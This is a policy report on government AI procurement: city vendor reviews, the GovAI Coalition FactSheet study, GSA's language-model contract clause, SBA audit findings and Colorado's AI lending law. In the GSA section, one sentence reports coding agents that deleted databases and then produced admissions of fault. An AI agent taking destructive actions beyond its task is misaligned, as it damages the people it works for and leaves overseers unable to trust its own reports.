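Three cities set up a separate AI review. An employee who wants an AI tool fills in a form or opens a support ticket, and IT specialists assess the risks and can ask the vendor for changes. For high-risk uses, some cities also require rules for staff, public reporting and regular checks after launch. San José's privacy office runs a similar review for technology purchases that involve AI.

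This kind of review can cover free tools only if the reviewers hear about them. One city was fairly confident that its reviewers would, because all its purchases go through a single online system. Most of the other cities had less centralised purchasing.

Reviewers also need the power to refuse a product. In one city, a vendor told an official that basic information about its model's performance was "proprietary". City policy required an AI review and treated that answer as unacceptable, so the official turned the product down. In other cities, reviewers could only advise, and many purchases went ahead even though the vendor had not met the city's standards.

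Vendors often declined to tell cities whether they would train models on city data, or how accuracy differed between demographic groups. The Carnegie Endowment (2024) describes an agency that was comparing bids for translation software when one vendor refused to give an accuracy figure, saying the measure was proprietary. The agency therefore could not compare that vendor's performance with the other bidders'.

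Statistics from vendors did not always help cities. A privacy specialist said her department asked vendors for figures such as R-squared, which measures how closely predictions fit the data, but did not know what value would be good enough. Cities wanted clear thresholds, but the guidance available to them left the choice of threshold to each city.

### A shared form for vendors

San José met the same reluctance in 2023, when it asked companies how their products handled privacy and data. Its staff found that colleagues elsewhere had the same problem. The GovAI Coalition first met in early November 2023, with about 50 agencies, according to its *Government AI Coalition* page. By August 2025 it had more than 850 public agencies, and members had shared over 100 cooperative purchasing contracts. If those contracts contain good AI terms, piggybacking could spread the terms as easily as it now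 spreads contracts that lack them.

In March 2024 the GovAI Coalition published free templates, including a contract addendum and a vendor form called the *FactSheet for AI Systems*. The addendum requires a vendor to plan for incidents, fix them and let the government monitor and audit the product's performance. In the form, vendors answer 23 open questions about the system's purpose, training, testing, performance and biases, and about when it works badly. Sacramento County copied the form for its *AI FactSheet*, and the State Bar of California took up the idea in its *Vendor AI FactSheet* (2026), which mixes tick-boxes with open questions.

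Many of the 23 questions have several parts. The one on performance covers the measures, the current results and how the user can monitor performance after launch. A useful question on updates is whether a customer can stay on the current model when a new one arrives. A vendor that uses a supplier's online service can promise this only until the supplier retires the model.

Other parts of the form fit products built on foundation models less well. Vendors have to give only a "general description" of the model, so a vendor could answer fully with "large language model" and not name the supplier or version. The form also has no separate question about the documents a chatbot searches.

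### What 39 vendors disclosed

Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University and a co-author studied how vendors fill in the form, and the co-author summarises their work in TechBetter's *New research*. They analysed 39 completed forms and held 19 interviews with vendors and government staff. The vendors ranged in size from one person to 200, which means many were small firms. Two researchers scored each form on a three-point scale from the Center for Democracy & Technology, an American advocacy group, and settled disagreements by discussion.

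The vendors were best at describing what their products were for. Sixteen of the 39 earned the top score on intended use and its limits. The other 23 left some doubt about what the product should or should not do.

On training data, 22 answers earned the lowest score, 10 the middle one and 7 the top. Weak answers mentioned "proprietary methods" or tens of thousands of images without saying what the images showed. In one answer with a middle score, the vendor of a chatbot for residents wrote that it trained its AI on pages its government customers had already published. If the chatbot runs on a supplier's foundation model, as most do, it probably searches those pages when somebody asks a question. The vendor would then have described retrieval and left out the training data. A city that took the answer literally might believe that the model had learned only from official pages.

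No vendor earned the top score for testing and performance. The lowest score probably went to 21 forms, which gave no results. Of these, 18 mentioned a measure, such as accuracy, but gave no number. If that count of 21 is right, the other 18 forms received the middle score. The study elsewhere puts the number of lowest scores at 22, but in a sentence that also covers training data, whereas 21 comes from its detailed discussion of performance results.

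The numbers that vendors did report were hard to use. One vendor claimed 90% accuracy in internal testing without describing the test. Another reported that its product cut report-writing time by 70 to 90%, but this does not measure whether the reports are correct. None of the vendors had tested on a public dataset, so a city could not compare two products even when both vendors reported a percentage.

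The vendors all completed the form voluntarily, and the interviewees all chose to work with the coalition. Vendors that avoid such forms probably disclose less. The scoring also involved judgement, because the scale was not written for this form. A stricter or more lenient reader would score some forms differently, but the lack of performance results in some forms does not depend on who scores them.

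### Why the answers are thin

Vendors often treat the form as an advertisement. The coalition keeps completed forms in a searchable registry, and small companies told the researchers they hoped to reach as many potential customers as possible. Some buyers encourage this, including one government employee who cared only whether a product solved the problem, not how it worked.

The same publicity makes vendors cautious. The GovAI Coalition's *AI FactSheet for Third Party Systems*, an earlier version of the form, warns that answers may become public. Even an answer sent privately to one city can be released through a public records request. Vendors worried that competitors would copy their prompts or fine-tuning methods, which may be most of what a small firm owns when its rivals rent the same model. They also had legal worries, especially smaller firms without lawyers or compliance staff.

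Some vendors cannot describe the training data because their supplier does not share it. Stanford (2025) reports that 13 model companies averaged 40 out of 100 on its transparency index, and the lowest group scored around 15. What suppliers do publish can also be hard to verify. *From Claim to Check* examined 61 public claims by 12 model creators and found that outsiders could directly verify only 21% of them using the information released with them. Some vendors proposed that the form offer standard entries for the common models, since "everyone is using GPT". This would save time, and the city would at least know which supplier it depends on.

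A supplier's secrecy can explain why a vendor leaves a question about training data blank, but not a question about performance. The vendor chose the documents, wrote the system prompt and can count how often its chatbot gives a wrong answer. It can publish that count without revealing its prompts. More likely, the vendor fears looking worse than a competitor that reports nothing, or it has no count. A team that tests informally, like many that van der Maden and colleagues interviewed, could report little except that accuracy is high. The forms alone cannot show which reason applies to which vendor.

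### Disclosure as the start of a conversation

The researchers recommend that agencies expect less of the form and use it to start a conversation with the vendor. Agencies should judge it by whether it gives them enough information to ask good questions. The vendor can then disclose more as trust grows. One government employee described a vendor that gave imperfect but honest answers because it "felt safe in the relationship". The researchers also advise the coalition not to certify products based on the form alone, and suggest adding audits, trials, and reports from agencies that already use the product.

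They are right about the form. A city would be making a mistake if it bought a chatbot because the vendor claimed "high accuracy", but rejecting every vendor that gives a vague answer might leave it with nobody to buy from. Small vendors in particular may have an honest answer that they would rather give in a meeting than post on a website.

The conversation is a weaker safeguard than the researchers suggest. A city needs someone with the time and knowledge to hold it, and employees of smaller cities in the earlier study often did not know what to ask. Trust also takes time to build, while a city's bargaining power is greatest before it signs. Johnson and colleagues heard of vendors that, once under contract, refused to hand over data or to let a city opt out of new AI features. If a vendor gives its best answers only to established customers, those answers come too late to influence the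 purchase. The evidence that conversations produce better disclosure consists of a few people's accounts, and nobody has compared what cities learned from the form with what they learned by following it up.

Procurement law can also restrict how cities vet vendors. In a GovAI Coalition Q&A, Portland staff said their procurement team had advised them that vetting AI vendors can be illegal in Oregon because of rules on transparency and fairness to vendors. A city with this problem could probably send every bidder the same written questions and announce in advance how it will score the replies. Competitors may be able to request written replies, so the questions should be ones a vendor can answer without revealing its methods.

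The Federation of American Scientists disagrees and wants states to require vendor fact sheets for winning and renewing contracts. It argues that a purchase can lock in a government's choices for years, and under some contracts for more than a decade. A mandatory form would cover vendors that now decline to fill one in, and small towns would not have to bargain for basic facts. But a vendor could still fill in a mandatory form with vague claims such as "high accuracy". Shen and colleagues (2026), in *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy*, find a similar gap between the information that disclosure policies produce and real changes in what developers do.

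The two proposals work better together than either does alone. A government could require short answers to a few closed questions, such as the name and version of the model, the number of test questions and the number the product got wrong. Vendors would be allowed to answer "not tested," which would make missing tests visible. Agencies could discuss bias, unusual cases and monitoring plans with vendors instead, since these depend on how each city will use the product. Neither step would cover purchases employees make with a purchasing card unless the city also lowered its threshold for AI or required a review of every AI tool.

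### Following up a vague answer

One vendor's entry for performance was that its chatbot "demonstrates high accuracy based on internal validation tests and from current customer feedback". Suppose a city wants a chatbot like this to answer residents' questions about permits and fees. The answer gives the buyer two things to pursue, the tests and the feedback, and the buyer can follow up with questions like these:

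| Question for the vendor | What the reply should settle |
|---|---|
| How many questions did you test, and where did they come from? | Whether they resemble what residents ask |
| Who decided which answers were right? | Whether anyone who knew the rules checked them |
| How many answers were wrong, and can we read them? | Whether the mistakes are trivial or costly |
| Which model and version did you test? | Whether the city would get the same one |
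| How many users gave feedback, out of how many? | Whether silence counts as satisfaction |
| What happens when the documents don't contain the answer? | Whether the chatbot refers people to staff or guesses |
| Can we run our own questions before we sign? | Whether it works with this city's rules |

Suppose the vendor replies that its staff wrote 150 questions from another city's website and the chatbot answered 138 of them, or 92%, correctly. Even if the 150 were a random sample of residents' questions, the true rate could be anywhere from about 87% to 95%, so the result would not show that the chatbot meets a target of 90%. The sample was not random, and people who write questions while looking at a web page tend to use its wording. That makes the right passage easier to find, so the chatbot will do worse on residents' questions.

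The city can learn more from the 12 wrong answers than from the percentage. If ten of them give the wrong opening hours, the vendor can probably fix the problem by correcting a document. If ten tell people they do not need a permit when they do, the city should not let the chatbot answer questions about permits until the vendor has fixed the fault and retested the chatbot.

The vendor might add that it ran the test on GPT-4o. That model is due to be shut down in January, so the 92% applies to a product the city could use for a few weeks at most. The city should ask for the same test on the replacement model, and for a contract clause requiring the vendor to repeat it whenever the model changes.

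If the vendor calls all of this proprietary, the city can still ask the last question in the table, which doesn't require the vendor to disclose anything. The city's permit staff write 100 questions with correct answers, the vendor gives them access to its system for a week, and the staff mark the results. A vendor that has never measured its accuracy may even welcome the help, and admitting that it has no measurements would be a better answer than the one on the form. If a vendor refuses to provide either the figures or the trial, the city has a good reason to choose another bidder.

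An employee who buys a $20 subscription will not get answers to most of these questions. She can still test the tool on the permit staff's questions during the first month, before showing it to any resident.

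## U.S. federal contract terms and agency audits

The U.S. government buys enough software to make testing a condition of the sale, while a small city can ask a vendor for test results but may not get them. In September 2026 the General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates contracts that other federal agencies can buy from, issued a standard clause for products that use large language models. GSA contracting staff have had to include the clause in new solicitations since October 19.

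On September 28, the day GSA posted the clause, the inspector general of the Small Business Administration (SBA) reported that the agency was piloting AI without a finished AI strategy or a functioning board to oversee it. An agency without these would have trouble using most of the rights in the clause.

### When the clause applies

The clause, numbered GSAR 552.239-7001, is a class deviation, which lets GSA change its purchasing rules before it completes a formal rulemaking. Koses (2026) explains in *GSA Acquisition Regulation (GSAR) Class Deviations in Response to Executive Order 14275* that staff may use such new language immediately, must use it from the effective date, and have discretion over contracts already signed. A deviation stays in force until GSA rescinds it or writes it into the permanent regulations.

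According to *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, an October 2026 alert from the law firm Wiley, the clause covers chatbots, agents, document tools and similar products if a language model is a material feature of the product and government data goes into it or comes out of it. The clause therefore protects an agency that buys a chatbot to answer applicants' questions. It doesn't cover a model that a consultancy's staff use for their own emails, unless the government also receives or uses the tool.

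The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement warned in its *Comments on Proposed GSA Clause, GSAR 552.239-7001* (2026) that if it was unclear when the clause applied, contracting officers might add it as a precaution. In the final version, the clause is automatically deleted from any contract where it does not apply, so adding it unnecessarily does less harm.

Where the clause applies, it overrides conflicting terms of service, including those a user accepts with a click. This matters for agencies, whose employees rarely read such terms and could not change them anyway. But the clause covers only language models, so an older kind of program that scores loan applications for fraud falls outside it, no matter how much harm its mistakes might do.

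### Notice and testing

A contractor must tell the government within seven calendar days about a material change that makes the model's output noticeably more biased, weakens its safeguards, or reduces its performance or truthfulness. The notice must describe the change, its purpose, how the contractor evaluated it, and any harm the contractor found. Zava (2026), in *AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window*, points out that the seven days run from when the contractor identifies the change. A vendor that never tests its product may identify nothing, and even a careful vendor can send the notice after residents have received worse answers.

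Before replacing a model, a contractor must make reasonable efforts to give the agency access to the old and new versions at the same time, for at least 30 days if the new version is major and 15 if it is minor. That is enough time to compare the two versions' answers question by question, but the requirement does not guarantee this access.

The window also depends on the model supplier. When the supplier decides to retire a model, the contractor need only tell the agency within five business days and make best efforts to provide the successor once it is available. Zava gives the example of Claude Sonnet 4.5. Anthropic announced on September 30, 2026 that it would retire the model on November 30. A contractor that used all five business days would have told its agency by October 7, leaving 54 days, enough for a 30-day comparison. OpenAI may give two weeks' notice for a preview model, in which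 case the same delay would leave about seven days. An agency that wants the full window should avoid products built on preview models.

The government may also run its own automated tests for bias, truthfulness, safety and other qualities it chooses. It can test the product as configured for its users, and the contractor must make best efforts to supply the tools to do so. For a chatbot, the agency can therefore test the system prompt and the document search along with the model. This right comes with the contract, so it continues after launch but doesn't let an agency test before signing, as the city buyers wanted to.

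Under GSA's June draft, the government could test without warning and keep its questions secret unless it cited biased output as the reason for acting against a contractor, according to Jenner & Block's *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data Safeguarding Requirements*. Secrecy prevents a vendor from tuning its product to the test, but also from finding out that an agency marked a correct answer wrong. A vendor should therefore at least see the questions it failed before it loses a contract.

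For agents, the contractor must provide a record of intermediate steps, the sources the system retrieved and any access by human reviewers, as far as the system records them. According to the clause, this record is "not a faithful explanation of the model's internal reasoning". That warning is sensible given the admissions of fault that coding agents generated after deleting databases. At the end of a contract, the contractor must delete the government's data and document the deletion in writing. The contractor must also delete fine-tuned weights and search indexes built from the data, unless the government directs otherwise.

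### Suspension and the cost of leaving

The government can suspend use of the model at any time. A contractor must report a material violation of the clause within 72 hours. If the government ends the contract because the contractor is at fault, it can recover the cost of taking the system out of service, up to 25% of the value of the affected order, as Will (2026) reports in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*. On a $400,000 order, a small vendor would owe at most $100,000 of that cost.

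The cap makes the risk easier for a ten-person firm to insure or plan for. But it may keep the agency from recovering its full costs, because moving records and retraining staff does not cost less when the order is smaller. An agency that paid $20,000 for a tool and then built a year of work around it could recover no more than $5,000 of those costs.

### Subcontractors and open models

Most vendors use another company's model, so the drafts had to settle who else the clause would bind. In *Revised GSA AI clause hasn't fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*, Will (2026) reports two industry objections to the June version. Palantir, which sells data software to governments, called it irrational to hold a platform company to standards for models it does not control, and wanted GSA to withdraw the rule altogether. Nvidia objected that the duties could fall on a developer that had published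 a model's weights and would never see any government data.

BSA, a software industry association, argued that contractors cannot "flow up" duties to model developers. PSC, an association of federal contractors, called the duties unworkable for developers of open-weight (downloadable) models (PSC, 2026).

GSA largely adopted Nvidia's principle that "obligations should follow the data, not the model's authorship". The final clause defines a subcontractor as a firm that supplies something for the contract and handles government data. If a vendor's chatbot sends questions to a supplier's online service, the supplier handles that data, so the vendor must pass the clause's duties on to it. If the vendor runs a downloaded model on its own machines, the model's developer receives no government data and has no duties under the clause.

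GSA conceded less to Palantir. The main contractor is still responsible to the government for the whole product, though it now has to make "best efforts" to vet its subcontractors. I think this division of responsibility is about right. The contractor is the only company that has signed an agreement with the agency, so excusing it entirely would leave the agency with no one to turn to. It can't retrain a model, but it can test the product, report changes and switch models.

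The clause treats open models differently according to how much their developers publish:

| Kind of model or component | What is public | Must the contractor pass on the foreign-control rules? |
|---|---|---|
| Fully open model | Architecture, weights, code and the data for training and testing | No |
| Open component | Source code under an open licence | No |
| Open-weight model | The weights, but not the training code and data | No exemption |

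Most popular downloadable models, including Qwen and Llama, belong in the last row. The distinction makes some sense because outsiders can inspect a fully open model more thoroughly for signs of foreign interference. But secret training data doesn't give a foreign government any more access to data on a contractor's own server. An open-weight model may be the cheapest way for a small vendor to keep federal data away from other companies, but the vendor will need advice on the foreign-control rules before choosing one.

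A small vendor that rents its model needs its supplier to accept the federal terms and confirm compliance, but a ten-person firm cannot negotiate with OpenAI as Microsoft can. *Public Comments of the Association for Competitive Technology* (2026) brought the burden on small businesses to GSA's attention. Such a firm will probably have to use a cloud service that has already accepted federal terms for other customers, which narrows its choice of models.

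### What GSA changed between the drafts

GSA first circulated a draft in January 2026, according to Holland & Knight (2026), and released another on March 6. Sheppard Mullin's *GSA's New Proposed "American AI" Clause for Schedule Contracts* (2026) describes a sweeping version that would have let the government use a model for "any lawful Government purpose". GSA released it through an update to its catalogue of standing contracts. This left little time for comment, and GSA then had to extend the deadline.

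The June draft relaxed some of these terms. It limited the government's licence to the purposes of the contract and let the contractor keep ownership of its model and its earlier material, as Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* explains. It also replaced a blanket ban on foreign AI components with a test of actual foreign control, according to PilieroMazza. GSA received more than 75 comments on that draft, then changed it again.

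| | June draft | Final clause |
|---|---|---|
| Subcontractors' duties | Depended on their role, such as developer or operator | Apply only if they handle government data |
| Suspension | Until the contractor fixed the problem | At any time |
| Cap on costs of taking a system out of service | A percentage set by the contracting officer | 25% of the affected order |
| Political content | No "partisan or ideological judgments" built in | "Reasonable efforts" at accuracy and objectivity |

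The change to suspension favours the government, while the other three changes mostly favour contractors. Alston & Bird reports that the June draft also required contractors to give 30 days' written notice before adding or replacing a model. An agency should include similar advance notice in its own contract, because a report within seven days of a fault comes too late to prevent it.

The political wording came from a July 2025 executive order that tells agencies to buy only models that follow "unbiased AI principles". The final clause drops the list of principles, but a contractor must still supply documents about them on request. Jessica Tillipman, a procurement law specialist at George Washington University, said the changes showed how unworkable the requirement was "both technically and contractually" (Will, 2026, *'Hallelujah'*).

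Civil liberties groups were relieved but still uneasy. The government can test a model for "unsolicited ideological content", and Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation pointed out that people will disagree about what that phrase means. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology thought an official could still use the accuracy wording to pressure a vendor, though with less leeway than before.

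Their concern matters for safety as well as free speech. A vendor that fears suspension over a vague standard may tune its product to please the current administration, which could make its answers less accurate. GSA could reduce the risk by publishing examples of what it counts as a failure, much as Singapore's guide advises firms to set a pass mark before they test.

### The budget office's rules for high-impact uses

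The clause gives agencies rights against vendors. The agencies' own duties come mainly from two memoranda that the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) issued in April 2025. M-25-21 covers using AI, and M-25-22 covers buying it. M-25-22 directs agencies to avoid dependence on one vendor, keep their data portable and stop vendors from training on non-public government data without permission. In September 2026, the Small Business Administration's inspector general was still holding the agency to OMB's AI directives.

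M-25-21 sets extra duties for high-impact AI, meaning AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions with a legal or otherwise significant effect on people's rights or safety. An agency must:

- test the system before using it, under realistic conditions;
- write an assessment of its purpose, its data and its likely effects;
- monitor it after launch;
- train the people who operate it;
- keep a person able to oversee the system and step in;
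- give those affected a way to appeal;
- seek feedback from users and the public.

Agencies had until April 2026 to comply or stop using the system. An agency's chief AI officer can waive a requirement if following it would increase the overall risk or seriously impede critical work. The agency must track each waiver, report it to the budget office and publish a summary. A pilot can go ahead without all the practices if it stays limited in scale and duration and the chief AI officer tracks it centrally.

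These duties depend on how an agency uses a system, not what it paid, so they avoid the weakness in the cities' cost thresholds. They also cover all kinds of AI, including the older fraud-scoring programs that GSA's clause leaves out. But they apply only if the agency itself first decides that a use is high-impact. Otherwise, it needs no appeal process or waiver. An agency with no waivers may therefore be following every rule, or it may have classified no uses as high-impact.

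Agencies must also publish a yearly inventory of their AI uses. Outsiders can check an agency's judgement only on the uses it lists.

### The Small Business Administration

The SBA lends to small firms and guarantees their loans, so an error in its AI could cause a firm to lose credit or be investigated. The inspector general's findings, which Bracken (2026) reports in *SBA gets another push to step up its AI game*, look worse when compared with the deadlines in M-25-21.

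| Requirement | Due | At the SBA in September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Convene an AI governance board | July 2025 | Not convened, and its charter unfinished |
| Publish an AI strategy | September 2025 | Not final |
| Adopt a policy on generative AI | December 2025 | None |
| Apply the minimum practices to high-impact uses | April 2026 | No process for identifying such uses |
| Publish an inventory | Every year | First one posted in March 2026, two months late |

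The inventory was also incomplete. The inspector general found that it did not list a Palantir pilot to detect fraud in pandemic relief loans. The SBA signed the $300,000 deal for the pilot in January 2026 and announced in July that it was expanding its work with the company.

SBA managers told the inspector general that the pilot was not high-impact, even though the model might flag loans as fraudulent. When there are many loans, investigators will open the ones the model flags and leave most of the rest, so the flag largely determines who comes under suspicion. A shop owner who has to find four-year-old payroll records and hire a lawyer has suffered a significant effect, even if the investigator later clears her. The managers could argue that a flag is only a lead for an investigator to assess, which has some force if investigators review every loan and the software only sorts them.

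The inspector general thought that the pilot met the budget office's definition, and I think that is the better reading. The exemption for pilots doesn't help the SBA either, because it requires central tracking and the agency had no process for collecting all its AI uses. The inspector general examined how the SBA governs AI, so these findings don't show that Palantir's model was inaccurate. Testing the model would require a sample of flagged and unflagged loans that investigators had checked without knowing which were flagged.

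The SBA said in its defence that it had spent the past year on cloud computing and more reliable networks, which it needed before it could adopt advanced tools. That may be true, but it did not need a new network to hold a board meeting. The agency agreed to all six recommendations, which include finishing its strategy, writing a policy on generative AI and setting up a process for finding high-impact uses. The recommendations remain open until it sends evidence that it has acted on them.

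The Government Accountability Office, which audits agencies for Congress, had already criticised the SBA in May for "not consistently" following the reporting rules. The SBA missed its deadlines for more than a year and went on buying AI, though other agencies may not be as far behind.

### Whether an agency can use its new rights

Suppose the SBA buys a chatbot through GSA to answer questions about loans, and the vendor gives notice that it will replace the model. The agency has 30 days with both versions. If its loan officers have already written 300 questions with checked answers, two officers could run both models, read the answers that changed and make a decision within a week. If nobody has written any questions, the staff will have to work out who is responsible and then spend most of the 30 days writing them.

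The right to suspend use of the product has a similar limit. A contractor can easily grant this right, and an agency can exercise it quickly. But if the agency has taken staff off the phones because the chatbot answers most questions, suspending it leaves applicants with nobody to ask. To make its threat to suspend credible, the agency needs a fallback, such as a second product or enough trained staff.

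GSA could do some of this work centrally by writing and running common accuracy and safety tests on products in its catalogue and sending agencies the results, as Singapore's technology agency does. An agency without a functioning AI board would then have to write only the test questions about its own programmes, rather than build a testing operation from nothing.

### AI at a dollar a user

Under OneGov, a GSA programme that negotiates prices for the whole government, Anthropic offered Claude to agencies for $1 per user. Will (2026), in *Anthropic extends its GSA OneGov deal for Claude by one month*, reports that the offer would run until October 31, 2026. Konkel (2026), in *(US)AI becomes GSA's first direct OneGov contract with a small business*, describes a small Maryland firm that will discount software licences and pilots under OneGov until September 30, 2028.

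Agencies benefit because they can try several models on their own work before committing much money, and because staff with an approved tool have less reason to paste letters into personal accounts. GSA can also put its clause in a central contract. But the Claude offer began before the clause, so the clause's terms would apply only if a contracting officer added them.

At $1 each, licences for 2,000 employees cost $2,000 in total. A purchase that small attracts little attention from budget staff, who often ask the first hard questions about a new system. The budget office's rules still apply, but they depend on someone recording the use. The SBA's inventory omitted a $300,000 contract, so an agency could easily miss a $2,000 one.

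The other worry is that an agency's staff may find it hard to switch by the time the discount ends. The economic model by Xu and colleagues predicts early discounts for that reason. *The Federal Government Is Rushing Toward AI* (Dudley, 2026) compares the AI offers with Microsoft's "free" security upgrade for federal customers in the early 2020s, under the heading "There's no such thing as a free lunch".

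Prices may stay low after the discounts end, because suppliers compete and the cost of running a given level of AI has been falling quickly. An agency can refuse an increase much more easily if it tries a rival product while the discount still applies. M-25-22 already directs agencies to plan for a change of vendor, but that planning takes staff time, which a $1 licence does not cover.

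## Colorado's exemption for small businesses and its repeal

GSA's clause binds companies that sell to the government, but it doesn't protect people when a private firm uses AI to make lending decisions about them. In 2024 Colorado passed a broad law on the use of AI in such decisions. It exempted deployers with fewer than 50 employees from some duties if they did not train the system on their own data. In May 2026, before that law took effect, the state replaced it with one that imposes fewer duties and has no exemption for small deployers.

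### Duties under the 2024 Act

The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024) regulated "high-risk" AI systems, meaning those that made, or were a substantial factor in making, a "consequential decision" about a Colorado resident. Such decisions included whether someone got a loan, a job, a home, insurance, health care or an essential government service.

Deployers had to use reasonable care to protect people from unlawful discrimination by the system. They had to run a programme to find and reduce that risk, and check each year that the system was not discriminating. They also had to write an impact assessment covering the system's purpose, data, performance and risks, and repeat it every year and within 90 days of any substantial modification. Finally, they had to describe their high-risk systems on their websites.

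The deployer also had to tell people about the system before using it to decide their case. If the deployer turned someone down, it had to give the main reasons, explain how far the system had contributed, let the person correct wrong data, and offer an appeal to a human where technically feasible.

### The exemption and a 30-person lender

A small deployer could skip the programme, the assessment, the yearly check and the website statement if it met these conditions for as long as it used the system:

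- It had fewer than 50 full-time equivalent employees.
- It did not use its own data to train the system.
- It used the system only for purposes the developer had disclosed.
- Any continued learning by the system relied on data from other sources.
- It gave consumers the developer's impact assessment, if the developer had supplied one with similar contents to the one the Act required.

A consumer lender in Denver with 30 employees, for example, might buy a tool that uses a foundation model to read applications and bank statements and score each applicant from 0 to 100. A loan officer sees the score and makes the decision, but the tool is still high-risk because the score can change the outcome. The lender is not a bank, so it can't use the Act's separate exemption for banks and credit unions whose regulators already impose equivalent rules.

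The lender later fine-tunes the tool on 4,000 of its own past loans. It has hired nobody, but it has lost the exemption.

| Duty under the 2024 Act | Before fine-tuning | After |
|---|---|---|
| Reasonable care | Yes | Yes |
| Notice, reasons, correction and appeal | Yes | Yes |
| Report any discrimination it discovers to the attorney general within 90 days | Yes | Yes |
| Risk programme | No | Yes |
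| Impact assessment and yearly check | No | Yes |
| Website statement | No | Yes |

The condition on training data makes sense if the exemption assumes that a small firm can rely on the developer's assessment of the tool. The developer never assessed the fine-tuned version, and fine-tuning can change a model in ways the training examples would not suggest. If the lender's officers were harder on some groups, the tool could also learn to repeat that bias.

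The condition is a rough test of risk, though. The lender could raise the score it requires from 40 to 60 and keep the exemption, even though this could change who gets a loan more than fine-tuning would. It could probably also keep the exemption if it wrote its lending policy into the system prompt. The Act required an impact assessment to describe any data the deployer had used to "customize" a system, but the exemption depended on the narrower word "train".

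### Why the Act never took effect

Governor Jared Polis signed the Act with reservations, saying it created a "complex compliance regime" and should be amended, and industry pushed back hard, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026). A bill to broaden the headcount-based exemption, the Colorado General Assembly's *SB25-318* (2025), did not pass. The Act's start date, originally February 1, 2026, had moved to June 30 by the time legislators replaced the Act, according to Scace's *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law* (2026).

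xAI, which develops the Grok models, sued on April 9, 2026. It argued that the Act's rules on discrimination would force developers to make their models' output match the state's preferred views. The U.S. Justice Department joined the case, claiming that the Act itself compelled and authorised discrimination based on race, sex and religion (Barnes & Thornburg's *DOJ Intervenes in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado’s Algorithmic Discrimination Law* (2026)). Squire Patton Boggs' *The Colorado AI Act Hits a Wall* (2026) describes the intervention as the federal government's first move to invalidate a state AI law under the president's December 2025 executive order. On April 27 the court temporarily barred Colorado's attorney general from enforcing the Act.

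A state working group proposed a narrower law on March 17. Legislators introduced a similar bill on May 1, and the state senate passed it on May 7, according to Proskauer's *Major Developments Put Colorado's AI Law on Ice Ahead of Implementation* (2026). The bill had support from both parties, and Governor Polis signed it on May 14.

### What the new law requires

The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) applies to decisions made on or after January 1, 2027. It covers technology that "materially influences" a consequential decision, which means that the output is more than a trivial factor and affects the outcome. The duty of care, the risk programme, the impact assessment and the reports to the attorney general are all gone. A deployer of any size must:

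- give notice that it uses such technology, which it can do with a prominent public notice or link;
- within 30 days of an adverse decision, describe in plain language the decision and the technology's part in it, and explain the person's rights;
- on request, explain how to correct inaccurate personal data, and offer a human review "to the extent commercially reasonable";
- keep records that show its compliance for at least three years after each decision.

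The law also covers nonprofits (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026, *A view from DC*). It applies to decisions about public benefits, but it defines a deployer as a "person doing business in Colorado", which leaves some doubt about whether it covers a county benefits office. Its special provisions for schools mention district complaint procedures, which suggests that legislators expected at least some public bodies to comply.

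The law exempts some tools that influence decisions. One exclusion covers fraud prevention, so a private lender's version of the SBA's fraud-flagging pilot would probably be exempt. Another covers tools that only summarise information for human review. If the lender replaced its score with a one-page summary of each application, it might have no duties under the law, even though a summary that left out an applicant's second income could lead the lender to reject her.

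### The lender under the new law

The lender puts a notice beside its online application form. An applicant scores 38, and the loan officer rejects her application. Federal law requires lenders to send a notice of refusal, and Colorado accepts that notice if it also covers the state's requirements. The lender therefore adds a few sentences to its usual letter, explaining that it used an automated score, how the score affected the decision, and how she can ask for more information, a correction or a review.

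She asks for her data and finds that the tool recorded her monthly income as $3,200 instead of $5,200. She has a right to have the income corrected but not the score, because the law excludes predictions and scores from that right. This makes the human review more important. The reviewer must have the training and authority to change the decision, and must look at evidence such as her bank statements rather than simply accept the score. The statute does not require the reviewer to be someone other than the officer who refused her.

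The phrase "commercially reasonable" might bring back some relief for small firms. A 30-person lender could argue that it has no staff to spare for reviews, and an applicant would have trouble proving otherwise. The 2024 Act required human review if it was technically feasible, which gave firms less room to argue that it was too expensive.

The lender depends on its vendor for part of the explanation. The vendor, as the developer, must describe the tool's intended uses, known limitations and categories of training data, and report material updates within a reasonable time. The supplier of the underlying foundation model will often have no such duty, because the law covers the maker of a component only if it designed, marketed or otherwise intended the component for this kind of decision. If an officer pasted applications into a general chatbot and asked it to rank them, the lender would still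 have its usual duties, but probably no developer would have to give the lender any documents.

Fine-tuning now makes little difference to these duties. A firm that modifies a tool for its own use does not become a developer, and no deployer has to assess its system. The lender can train the tool on 4,000 old loans and use it without testing, as long as the lender sends the letters.

A small business could still lose a discrimination case. The law divides fault between developer and deployer according to what each did, so a lender that trained bias into the tool would probably bear more of the fault. Neither can use a contract to shift liability for its own discrimination to the other. This protects small deployers, which usually have to accept a vendor's standard terms.

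### Checking decisions and checking systems

PYMNTS's *Colorado Refines, Rather Than Retreats From, AI Regulation* (2026) describes the change as a shift in focus from the technology to its real-world outcomes, but this is true only of outcomes for individuals. An applicant who was refused because the tool used the wrong income can get her case fixed, which a yearly impact assessment would not have done for her. But she sees only her own refusal, so she can't tell whether the tool gives lower scores to older people in general.

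The lender may also be unable to tell whether its approval rates really differ by age. Suppose it handles 600 applications a year, 60 of them from people over 65, and approves 50% of the older applicants and 60% of the others. If the true approval rates were equal, a gap at least this large would still occur by chance about 14% of the time. If a vendor combined the same results from 20 such lenders, a gap this large would very rarely occur by chance, but the vendor would still have to check whether differences in income or debt explained it.

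So the vendor can better test a standard tool for discrimination, if its customers share their results. It can't pool results for a version that only one lender uses, which is another reason to treat fine-tuned tools differently. The lender can still score 100 old applications twice, changing only the applicant's age, and see whether the scores fall. This simpler test takes perhaps a day, but it would miss indirect discrimination, such as low scores for neighbourhoods where many older people live.

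### Whether size should matter

The case against size exemptions is that a refused applicant loses the same loan whether the lender has 30 employees or 3,000. Headcount is also a poor guide to how many people a firm affects, because a 30-person lender with a good scoring tool can process tens of thousands of applications. A fixed threshold penalises growth too, since under the 2024 Act that lender would have needed a risk programme on the day it reached 50 full-time employees.

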